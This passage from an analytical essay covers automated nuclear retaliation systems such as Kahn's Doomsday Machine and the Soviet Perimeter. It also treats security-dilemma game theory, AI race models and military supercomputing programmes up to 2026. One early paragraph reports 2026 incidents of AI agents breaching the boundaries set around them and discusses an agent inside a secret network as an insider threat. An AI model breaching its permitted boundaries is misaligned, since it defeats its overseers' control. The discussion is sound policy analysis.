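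Security makes testing harder. Engineers can't write and try out code interactively inside an enclave, where every program needs approval first. They can build an unclassified replica, but it will lack the real data and perhaps the real faults. Testing on the live system risks a repeat of NORAD's false alarm of 1979. A good test site needs to closely resemble the secret system, which makes it expensive and worth guarding too.

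The rules are also hard for people to operate. The US military has given itself until the end of fiscal 2027 to reach its target level of "zero trust", in which a network checks every request instead of trusting users who are already inside. This is close to the reference monitor's first requirement, applied to a whole network. Stanton told the conference that expecting a combatant command to run such a system without proper training was "a dream". He also wants to automate changes to network settings so that defenders can keep up with enemies using AI, but he warned that doing so before the department simplifies its networks would be dangerous.

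Incidents in 2026 showed that AI agents can breach the boundaries around them. Stanton told Harper that the Pentagon needs no special defences against this, because the same measures keep out an AI-driven attack whether or not anyone intended it. That seems right for an agent trying to get in from outside, but less convincing for one already inside, which the military has installed on a secret network and given files, tools and permissions. Thiergart and colleagues treat such an agent as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect most defences against spies to work against it too, but their draft contains none designed for it.

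## Automatic retaliation and systems built to resist being stopped

Measures that stop an enemy from switching off a computer can also stop its owner from doing so, which is dangerous if the computer can launch weapons. The extreme case is a system that retaliates for a nuclear attack without further human approval. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, analysed an imaginary one in 1960, and the Soviet Union later built a real system that partly resembles it.

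### Kahn's machine and his six tests

Kahn (1960) imagined spending $10 billion on a device that could destroy the earth. Its owners would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set it off, so any Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would also die.

Kahn did not want anyone to build this "Doomsday Machine". According to *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a magazine's reprint of part of his book *On Thermonuclear War*, he was attacking the common belief that any nuclear war would be total and unstoppable. He named six qualities that a deterrent should have and compared the machine with existing weapons:

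| A deterrent should be | Kahn's verdict on the Doomsday Machine |
|---|---|
| Frightening | As frightening as anything anyone could devise |
| Inexorable (once triggered, nothing stops it) | Almost indestructible, with no person who might lose their nerve |
| Persuasive | Simple enough for anyone to understand |
| Cheap | Probably, compared with current spending on weapons |
| Not prone to accident | Better than complicated forces spread over many sites, but still not acceptable |
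| Controllable | No |

The machine fails the last test because, if deterrence fails, nobody can stop it from killing everyone. Letting leaders decide whether to trigger it would not make it acceptable, since Kahn doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few people such power over the whole world. In two years of briefings, he found that military officers disliked the idea and senior civilians disliked it even more. It appealed mostly to scientists and engineers who thought only about making deterrence as effective as possible.

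Kahn also asked whether a state should accept a more reliable deterrent that would kill ten times as many people if it failed. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an ordinary deterrent has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year and that a failure would kill 100 million people, while the improved one halves the risk but would kill a billion. The expected deaths per year are

ordinary deterrent: 0.01 × 100 million = 1 million
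improved deterrent: 0.005 × 1 billion = 5 million.

The improved deterrent would have to cut the risk tenfold to break even. Ordinary people seem to lean the same way. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts from Kahn's books, describes a choice between an invulnerable defence that carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war and one that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack. Most people chose the second.

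### Why giving up control can strengthen a threat

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why anyone might want a weapon they could not stop. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this and holds out for more. So the buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him

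$17,000 + $5,000 = $22,000,

which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by making it too expensive for himself to give way.

Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he thought of binding oneself as a way to bargain when he was a graduate student, and only later saw how it applied to nuclear strategy. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is hard to believe, because retaliating afterwards does not bring anyone back. A machine that retaliates automatically removes the doubt. In Schelling's example, a man who visibly carries explosives that will kill him and any attacker is safer from assault if he can't control them. If the threat works, it never has to be carried out.

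The method works only if the other side knows about the commitment before it acts. The terms must also be precise, because if they leave room for judgement, the other side will expect the side making the threat to find an excuse not to carry it out. The method is also safe only if one side uses it. Kahn's example was a computer that would blow up the world if the Soviet Union broke any rule on a published list. The Soviet Union would rush to publish its own list, and the first rule on each would probably forbid the other side's machine.

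Schelling also points out that once a threat has failed, both sides want to undo it. The rigidity that made the threat believable can then only do harm. Even the house buyer's bet could be undone, because the seller could pay the third person a small sum to cancel it. A commitment is certain to hold only if nobody who might want to release it can do so, including the person who made it.

### How Perimeter works

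Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, was the Soviet answer to the fear that an attack would leave nobody alive to order retaliation. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together its workings from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. In outline:

1. In a crisis, the general staff, the highest military body, sends a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. This switches the system on.
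2. Instruments watch for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in contact with the general staff.
3. If both happen, the equipment assembles a complete launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. These rockets launch themselves and broadcast the order while flying over the missile fields for about half an hour.
5. The nuclear missiles fire, with no action by their own crews.

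Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired Soviet general, said in 1992 that the sensors checked for a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure. Grunge's *Inside Russia's Doomsday Machine*, which quotes him, adds that the system would then wait some time for communication from Moscow.

On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what seemed an unremarkable test. Blair identifies it as a rehearsal of Perimeter. The first missile carried the launch order, and the second, a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, received it and flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that the system went on combat duty in 1985 and credits Colonel Valery Yarynich with getting it to work.

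People disagree about how much of Perimeter is automatic. Blair says a small team in the bunker has to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and machines do the rest. West Hawaii Today calls the system partially automatic. TWZ's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* says that experts described it for years as entirely automatic, but that this is now in dispute. The article also likens Perimeter to an American system that used a rocket to broadcast launch orders.

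The dispute matters because a crew that has to act can also refuse, but the crew would have little basis for refusing. They would know that Moscow was silent and that the instruments had registered explosions, the same two facts the equipment uses. A crew sent to the bunker in a crisis, with orders for exactly this situation, would have few reasons to doubt the instruments, unlike Petrov in 1983.

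It is also unclear what remains of Perimeter today. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it and kept it constantly on alert, presumably meaning that it was ready for the general staff to switch on. *Wired* reported in 2009 that it was still in operation (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost*, 2009), drawing on an interview with Yarynich, a former colonel (IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*). Both claims are old. The system must at least have changed since Blair described it, because it was then meant to fire missiles based in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and those countries had given up their Soviet nuclear weapons by the end of 1996.

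### The case for it, and the objections

The best argument for Perimeter is that it lets leaders wait. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, attributes the argument to Yarynich. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing retaliation would follow even if everyone with authority to order it died. Without such a system, the leader may feel forced to launch on warning.

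Whether this makes war less likely depends on two numbers that nobody has. Suppose that a convincing false warning arises in one crisis in 20, that leaders with no such backup would launch on one in ten of these warnings, and that leaders with Perimeter would always wait. It would then prevent an accidental war in

1/20 × 1/10 = 1/200

of crises. On these invented figures, Perimeter makes everyone safer only if the chance that it fires by mistake during a crisis is below 1 in 200. Blair says that the risk of an accidental launch is impossible to know, but clearly rises in a crisis, which is when the general staff would switch the system on.

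Another weakness in the argument is that Perimeter preserves the order to fire but does not protect the missiles. A Soviet leader who waited could still lose the missile silos to an American attack, so Perimeter could reassure a leader only to the extent that other weapons, such as missiles on trucks, would survive. The wiki's claim that the system eliminates retaliation on a false alarm is too strong, since a leader afraid of losing the silos might still fire early.

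The best-known objection to Perimeter is that the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it could not have deterred American leaders who had never heard of it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet leader likewise installs a doomsday machine before telling anyone, and a rogue American commander sends the bomber that sets it off. Kubrick took the idea of the machine from Kahn, according to a book excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW. According to IEEE Spectrum, Perimeter has been an open secret since 1993, eight years after it went on duty.

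This objection seems decisive against Perimeter as a threat, but it does not affect the argument about waiting, because the system could calm Soviet leaders even if only they knew about it. Secrecy may even have helped, since an enemy who knew where the bunker and antenna were could have targeted them first.

Perimeter could also misread events. Requiring both explosions and a loss of contact looks like a strong safeguard. Suppose that, in a given crisis, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the line to the general staff fails for some innocent reason and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the sensors wrongly report an explosion. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in a million. But a single real explosion near Moscow, from an accident with a Russian warhead or one stray missile, could set off the sensors and cut the line together. If the chance of that is 1 in 100,000, the total risk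 is

1 in a million + 10 in a million = 11 in a million,

and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

Leaders can also lose contact for political reasons. On 18 August 1991, plotters in Moscow cut every line to the house in Crimea where President Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday, including those of the officers who guarded his nuclear codes (The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*). This alone would not have met Perimeter's conditions, because the instruments monitored contact with the general staff and there were no explosions. But Perimeter did not check whether the general staff was obeying the lawful government. Gorbachev could no longer order a strike, while the officers able to switch on Perimeter kept that power. Blair says the Russian military held all the codes needed for an all-out attack.

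### What keeps an enemy out can keep the owner out

Perimeter and Kahn's machine both show a general design conflict, in which measures that make retaliation more certain also make it harder to stop. Burying a trigger protects it from bombs but makes it harder for its owner to reach. Making it ignore outside messages defeats an enemy's false order to stand down, but also blocks a real one. Without people in the process, a loss of nerve can't prevent retaliation, but there is also no one to notice a mistake.

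The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be quite sure that its purpose is what they really want. Being able to switch it off isn't enough, because a fast machine may finish before anyone realizes they should stop it. He also expected that designers would have to train any machine for nuclear war on war games, since nobody could give it enough experience of real wars. If the games were scored wrongly, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. Payne's games with language models rewarded escalation with territory, which makes this risk easy to imagine.

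If only the owner can produce a valid code, the machine can obey the owner's order to stop and ignore forgeries. The designer must still decide what the machine does when it receives no message, which could mean that the owner is dead or merely cut off. If it holds fire, it is fail-safe, but an enemy can defeat it by killing the people who would give the order. If it fires, it is "fail-deadly", the term Blair uses for Perimeter's activation message, and a broken telephone line can help set it off.

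Designers have several ways to make that choice less dangerous.

**Two-person control** can guard a launch as well as a set of model weights. Schelling notes that assigning guards in random pairs makes them harder to bribe and also protects them from threats. If each of two officers would wrongly fire on a false alarm one time in ten, and they judge independently, both would do so only one time in a hundred. The price is that either can block a genuine order. If each wrongly refuses one time in ten, the chance that at least one refuses is

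1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

Two officers looking at the same instruments are unlikely to judge independently, so the two-person rule protects much better against a rogue officer than against false data.

**Separate keys** can do better than one might expect. Suppose that three command posts each hold part of a code, that any two parts are enough to fire, and that each post has an even chance of surviving an attack. The chance that at least two survive is

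3 × (1/2)³ + (1/2)³ = 1/2,

the same as for a single post holding the whole code. Yet a wrongful launch now needs two disloyal posts. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, independently of the others, the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in a million. This is a real gain, and it costs nothing in survival on these figures.

The protection ends when the holders hand over their keys. Perimeter's bunker can't form a valid order in peacetime because it lacks part of the code, but the general staff supplies that part at the start of a crisis. Podvig (2025) describes a similar limit in early Soviet practice, when special units looked after the warheads until a missile was in its silo, then fitted the warhead and handed the armed missile to its crew. Blair wanted both countries to store warheads apart from their missiles, which would make a hasty launch physically impossible but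 would also make the storage sites tempting targets.

A **time limit** could switch the system off after a day unless the general staff renewed the order, so that nobody could leave it running by accident. A system that ran for only five days in ten years would be off for 99.9 per cent of the time, though those five days would be the most dangerous ones. The renewal rule also needs an exception in case an attack has killed the staff, which means the system must again interpret their silence.

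The other form is a delay before firing. A bank's time lock prevents a robber from forcing the manager to open the vault, because the manager can't open it early. A retaliatory system could likewise wait a day after the last explosion, while survivors tried to reach it with an order to stop. Of the possible answers, this does the most to address false data, since new information can arrive during the delay. It suits only a state whose weapons would survive the day, and such a state has less need of an automatic system. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960), Schelling similarly wanted forces able to survive an attack, so that they did not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

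The United States dealt with the fear of losing its leaders mainly by giving other people authority to retaliate. Blair says that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders could order a nuclear strike in response if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are close to Perimeter's. Unlike a sensor, a commander can look for more evidence, but can also panic or exceed their authority. Blair called the arrangement America's version of the doomsday machine and wanted the president to revoke it.

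### What a promise of human control rules out

In November 2024 the United States and China affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise clearly rules out Kahn's machine, but it may not rule out Perimeter. A Russian official could argue that people control Perimeter because generals decide to switch it on and a crew staffs it. A critic would answer that switching it on before anyone knows whether an attack will come is not a decision to retaliate for that attack. A promise would rule out Perimeter only if it required a person to decide after seeing evidence of an attack and left that person free to refuse.

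The American practice of giving commanders advance authority would pass even that stricter test, because a commander decides at the time. It would fail only if the promise also required the country's political leader to make the decision. The term "human control" therefore does not specify which human must decide, or when.

Outsiders would also have trouble checking such a promise. American intelligence watched the two missiles of the 1984 test and saw nothing unusual, since a missile looks the same whether an officer or a machine launched it. Schelling observed that a public pledge binds because breaking it damages the pledger's reputation, which happens only if others can see the breach. An inspector would need access to the bunker, the software and the crew's orders, which are among the things a nuclear state most wants to hide. Without that access, the promise depends mainly on people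 inside each government, who could cite it when someone proposes to remove the crew.

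## How rivalry between states drives these projects

Soviet leaders built Perimeter to protect their own country, but it also created a new risk that Americans would be killed by accident. This problem is called the security dilemma, and the standard account of it is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978). Jervis contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without frightening the neighbours. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built a fleet in reply, Britain saw it as a threat of invasion.

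### Fear, aggression and prestige

A state may also buy the same weapons or computers to take something from others, or to gain prestige by being seen in first place. A frightened state would slow down if it could be sure that its rival would too, whereas an aggressor would take advantage of the rival's restraint. A state that wants prestige would carry on even if nobody threatened it, but it would have little use for a computer that it had to keep secret.

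Governments have mistaken each of these motives for the other. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that only a guilty nation had reason to fear the NATO treaty. By that reasoning, any rival that objects to a state's weapons must be hostile. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake and treated Hitler as a man with limited, legitimate grievances.

Jervis argues that the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Weapons-simulation computers make defensive and offensive purposes hard to tell apart. El Capitan, for example, helps both to maintain old warheads and to develop the W93. Warning computers are somewhat easier to recognise as defensive. Around 1960 some American analysts thought that both sides would gain if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack,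 since a state that can survive a surprise attack has less reason to fire early. A rival's reliable warning system could benefit a state for the same reason, provided that the rival uses it to check alarms and not to launch faster.

### Two games

Suppose two states must each decide whether to build a large military computer, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much one state values each outcome. The other state's values are the same with the roles reversed.

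| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 1 |
| We build | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, then

value of holding back = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p
value of building = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

A state does at least as well by holding back as by building when p, the chance that the other state holds back, is one half or more. Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but if each thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that the other will hold back, both will build. Game theorists call this situation the Stag Hunt, after a story by Rousseau in which hunters catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

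Now raise the value of building alone from 3 to 5, perhaps because the computer would give its owner a decisive military lead. Then

value of building = 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p,

which is always exactly 1 more than the value of holding back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both states build and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 4. Trust doesn't help in a single round of this game, because even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by building.

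It matters a great deal, then, whether a government thinks it is in the first game or the second, and the way officials describe the choice can determine which one it thinks it is in. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain an advantage. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, they would spend a lot of money and neither would gain an advantage. The memorandum therefore favoured building, but it left out the possibility that neither would build, which is the outcome worth 4 in the table above.

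Making it less dangerous to hold back alone also changes the result. If holding back alone is worth 1.5 instead of 1 in the first game, restraint is the better choice once p reaches one third. Opponents of a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb made a similar argument. They thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters expected a Soviet lead to bring almost certain catastrophe.

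The second game is more hopeful if the states play it repeatedly. Suppose that each holds back until it sees the other build, and then builds for ever. A state that breaks the truce gains 1 immediately (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). If each round has a probability w of leading to another, the expected number of later rounds is w ÷ (1 − w), so restraint pays when

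2w ÷ (1 − w) ≥ 1, or w ≥ 1/3.

A bargain between rival states works only if each side can see what the other has done. Inspectors could easily find a 35-megawatt computing centre but would struggle to discover what programs it runs. Jervis recommends inspection, and also dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that a state loses little if the other side cheats.

In a third game, Chicken, the worst outcome for both sides is that both build. Automatic launch systems may fit this game, since two of them could trigger each other. If they do, a state whose rival has one does best to go without, but each side has a reason to convince the other that it won't back down.

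### When being careful costs speed

In these games a state either builds or holds back. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, instead ask how carefully competitors will build if caution slows them down. Their model is about the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest

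score = capability − safety

wins the race. Its AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If one team has capability 1.2 and safety 0.9, it scores 0.3. A less able team with capability 1.0 and safety 0.5 scores 0.5, so it wins, with an even chance of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

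The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n teams choosing the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, it raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and each extra chance of winning is worth s × e. In return, it adds the same tiny amount of disaster risk in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

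s × e ÷ μ = 1/n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. Safety rises with μ, because when skill varies widely a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
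|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. When all competitors have full information, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 therefore gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

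These patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When μ and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than to know only its own.

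The model's result depends mostly on the assumption that more safety always slows a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objects that teams may need some safety to build anything that works in the real world. The model also assumes that there is only one prize and that the teams choose once, with no chance to make or enforce an agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster gives every team the same payoff of 0. If the disaster hurt the winner more than the others, the winner would have more reason to be careful.

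The finding about information may not hold when rivals can agree to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. In this model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Both results can hold if secrecy removes the temptation to react to a close rival but also prevents anyone from checking whether promises are kept. In that case, a government that hopes for a treaty should want more openness than one that expects no agreement.

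The model fits frontier AI better than it fits weapons simulation. Weapons simulation has no end point that El Capitan must reach before LineShine, and a computer that keeps crashing gives its owners no lead over a rival.

### Do people behave this way?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a race for at least five rounds. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

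Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 and that their general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked further and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so, with about 1.8 times the odds in one version of the analysis.

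The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just chosen Safe, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The estimates point slightly the other way for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent. The setback in the experiment affected only the player who took the risk, whereas the disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model affects all players. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness than that falling behind causes it. It also tested individuals, who don't have to answer to generals, voters and auditors.

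### Strategic Computing and the Japanese challenge

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a government-backed effort to build computers that could reason. *Project START* lists the programmes that emerged in response, among them Alvey in Britain, ESPRIT in Europe and the American industry consortium MCC. The US Defense Department had its own programme, Strategic Computing, from its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA itself owed its existence to rivalry, since the US government created it after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, according to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

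*Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's plan for the programme, justifies it by arguing that American forces would have to hold off larger armies and that existing computers could not adapt to surprises. In one then-recent conflict, a radar that could follow aircraft automatically had lost all its targets when four planes flying together suddenly split up in four directions. Correcting the software took several days, even though it was treated as an emergency. DARPA wanted about $600 million over five years for the technology and for three military applications: a vehicle that could drive itself, a computer assistant for pilots and a system to help run a naval battle.

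Congress cared more about Japan. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He urged it to spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested for the first year. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, whose research had long depended on DARPA money, had helped create the alarm with a book about the Japanese project and testimony to Congress.

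DARPA's leaders didn't share the alarm. Its director, Robert Cooper, and the head of its computing office, Robert Kahn, had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and heading in the wrong direction. Cooper later admitted that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress, and said he had gone to Japan to gather material for that purpose.

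Japan was an ally with a civil research programme, so this was hardly a security dilemma, although some American officials worried about depending on Japanese chips for weapons. The supposed Japanese lead helped to bring in the money, but DARPA's own staff decided how to spend it. Not all of their advisers agreed. Robert Everett, one of the designers of SAGE, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed faster computers.

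DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993 through its Strategic Computing program. At a conference in 1985, one participant said, "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money." The program produced some notable technical successes but not the promised thinking machines, and DARPA turned to high-performance computing instead.

### A computer that measured fear

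The Soviet computer model RYaN is a much better example of the security dilemma. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for the White House, explains how it worked. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed the model in the 1970s and brought it into use in 1979. It combined 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data, and about 200 employees kept it up to date. The model set the total power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it:

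| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score in 1984 |
| 40 | Dangerously weak |

The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they treated a measure of strength as a warning about intentions. Because the score was relative, it could fall even if the Soviet Union lost nothing. If American power grew by a third while Soviet power stayed the same, a score of 60 would become

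60 ÷ 1.33 = 45.

The score was the same whether the Americans wanted the extra power for attack or for defence. The people who chose the data also reportedly relied on the factors they thought had decided the Second World War, which may have been a poor guide to a nuclear war.

The KGB meanwhile told its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise attack. New American missiles in West Germany added to the fear because the Soviets calculated that they could reach Moscow with about eight minutes' warning, although their actual range was too short. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise did nothing in response, which the Advisory Board thought was right but attributed to instinct.

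It is unclear how much the computer influenced Soviet leaders. The Politburo, the small group that ruled the country, reportedly received its results every month, and most of its senior members had trained as engineers, so they may have trusted a numerical score. But the Advisory Board found no link between the model and any war plan. It repeated a claim that the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks if the score had fallen below 40, but censors removed the source of that claim from the public version. Little independent evidence supports the details. The National Security Archive has found an American document that mentions a computerised Soviet method of comparing the two sides' strength, and the defector Oleg Gordievsky also described such a computer.

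Sources agree more that the Soviet fear was real. American intelligence estimates in 1984 dismissed the alarm as propaganda, but the Advisory Board rejected that conclusion, and CIA (1997) also judged that genuine fear was closer to the truth.

### What India and China built after refusals

Export controls are also part of this dilemma. A state that refuses to sell computers to a rival makes itself safer by keeping the rival weak, but it also gives the rival a reason to stop depending on imports.

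In the 1980s India wanted a powerful Cray supercomputer for research. The US government feared that India might also use it for nuclear weapons or missiles, and allowed only the sale of a smaller Cray for weather forecasting. India then set up its own development centre, C-DAC, in 1988. In 1991 the centre unveiled PARAM 8000, which ran many inexpensive British-designed processors in parallel. India still depended on foreign chips, but these were much easier to buy than a Cray. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite the refusal. It had already carried out a nuclear explosion in 1974, before it had any such machine, so the lack of a supercomputer was probably never the main obstacle.

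In 2015 the United States blocked sales of Intel processors to four Chinese supercomputing institutions, citing work on nuclear weapons. One of them, a centre in Guangzhou, ran Tianhe-2, then the fastest machine in the TOP500 ranking, and had planned to upgrade it with the chips. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place at 93 petaflops with processors designed in China. Tianhe-2 was upgraded with a Chinese accelerator chip instead, and its speed rose from 34 petaflops to 61 in the 2018 ranking.

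China was developing its own chips before the refusal. An earlier Sunway machine had used Chinese processors in 2011, and sixteen months is too short to design a processor and build the world's fastest computer around it. The refusal probably sped up this work, delayed one machine and helped people in China who wanted to buy Chinese chips. It might have achieved more against a country with no chip designers of its own.

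### China's programmes in 2025 and 2026

LineShine, which uses Chinese processors, shows how much China's chip designers have progressed. But its weaker result on AI-type work, and the millions of American AI chips that Chinese companies have asked to buy, suggest that Chinese-made chips still can't meet the demand for AI.

LineShine appears in the ranking, unlike the new Sunway machine on which Chinese scientists ran a calculation that won a leading prize in 2021. A country that expects sanctions has reason to hide a fast computer. Publishing a record score is more consistent with competing for prestige or trying to show that the sanctions have failed. Outsiders can't tell from a ranking or a prize whether the Chinese armed forces use either machine.

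Chinese purchasing records provide better evidence about military AI. In 2025, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were private companies and universities without a long history of defence work. The notices show what the armed forces wanted to buy, but not whether it worked.

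Chinese claims about performance need the same caution as American ones. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their system, which used a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. According to Reuters, they compared this with 48 hours for human planners. That is about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too short for a person to do much planning.

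China says it keeps its nuclear weapons at the minimum needed for its security and would never use them first, but the Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese forces describes a growing arsenal and progress towards launching on warning. Both accounts could be sincere. A country whose missiles sit in known silos may want faster warning because it fears an American first strike, while the computers and satellites that provide it make American planners worry about a Chinese launch by mistake.

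### Laboratories, contractors and budgets

States might also build these computers because people at home benefit. Laboratories want better equipment, companies want contracts, and members of Congress want jobs in their districts. A small benefit of this kind can change the first game above. Suppose that building a computer brings a government an extra 1 at home, whatever the rival does. Then

value of building = 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p
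value of holding back = 1 + 3p.

The two are equal only if p is 1, so any doubt about the rival is now enough to make a state build. Jervis reaches the same conclusion without numbers, and says that pressure from a military-industrial complex makes it especially hard for peaceful states to cooperate.

The history of American weapons computing supports the domestic explanation well. The United States began stockpile stewardship, and its largest programme of weapons supercomputers, in 1995, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia was poor. If fear of a rival were the main cause, spending should have fallen after the Soviet collapse. The end of nuclear testing and the laboratories' need for a new task explain the timing better. Rivalry still mattered indirectly, because without other nuclear powers the country would have had less reason to keep its warheads.

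Rivalry decided the timing of SAGE, since the large spending came two months after a Soviet thermonuclear test. Rivalry does not explain why the Air Force chose MIT's design over Michigan's.

Lobbyists for a new computer will always mention a foreign rival, so their public statements can't show how much the rival matters. Comparing what officials say in public with what they tell one another is more useful. In the Strategic Computing case, Cooper warned Congress about Japan while believing that Japan was behind. In the Soviet war scare, however, Soviet leaders spoke of an American attack in secret meetings and directives as well as in the newspapers, which was one of the Advisory Board's main reasons for thinking that they meant it.

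Outsiders have mostly public statements about El Capitan and LineShine. The records needed for a comparison may take a long time to appear. The Advisory Board finished its review in February 1990, but the National Security Archive could not publish it until October 2015.

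## Government-owned AI supercomputers: the case and the objections

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $29.5 billion for AI supercomputers and secure data centres to hold them. That would buy 49 machines at the $600 million cost of the El Capitan supercomputer. The plan, called the AI Arsenal, would replace scattered clusters of chips with a network of government-owned computing sites. An official told DefenseScoop that the sites would serve the rest of the federal government as well as the armed forces.

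### What the money would buy

The $29.5 billion is part of a larger request. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, asks for $46.0 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal". The Russian state news agency went through the budget papers and divided the total into three, in RIA Novosti's *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*:

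| Part of the request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
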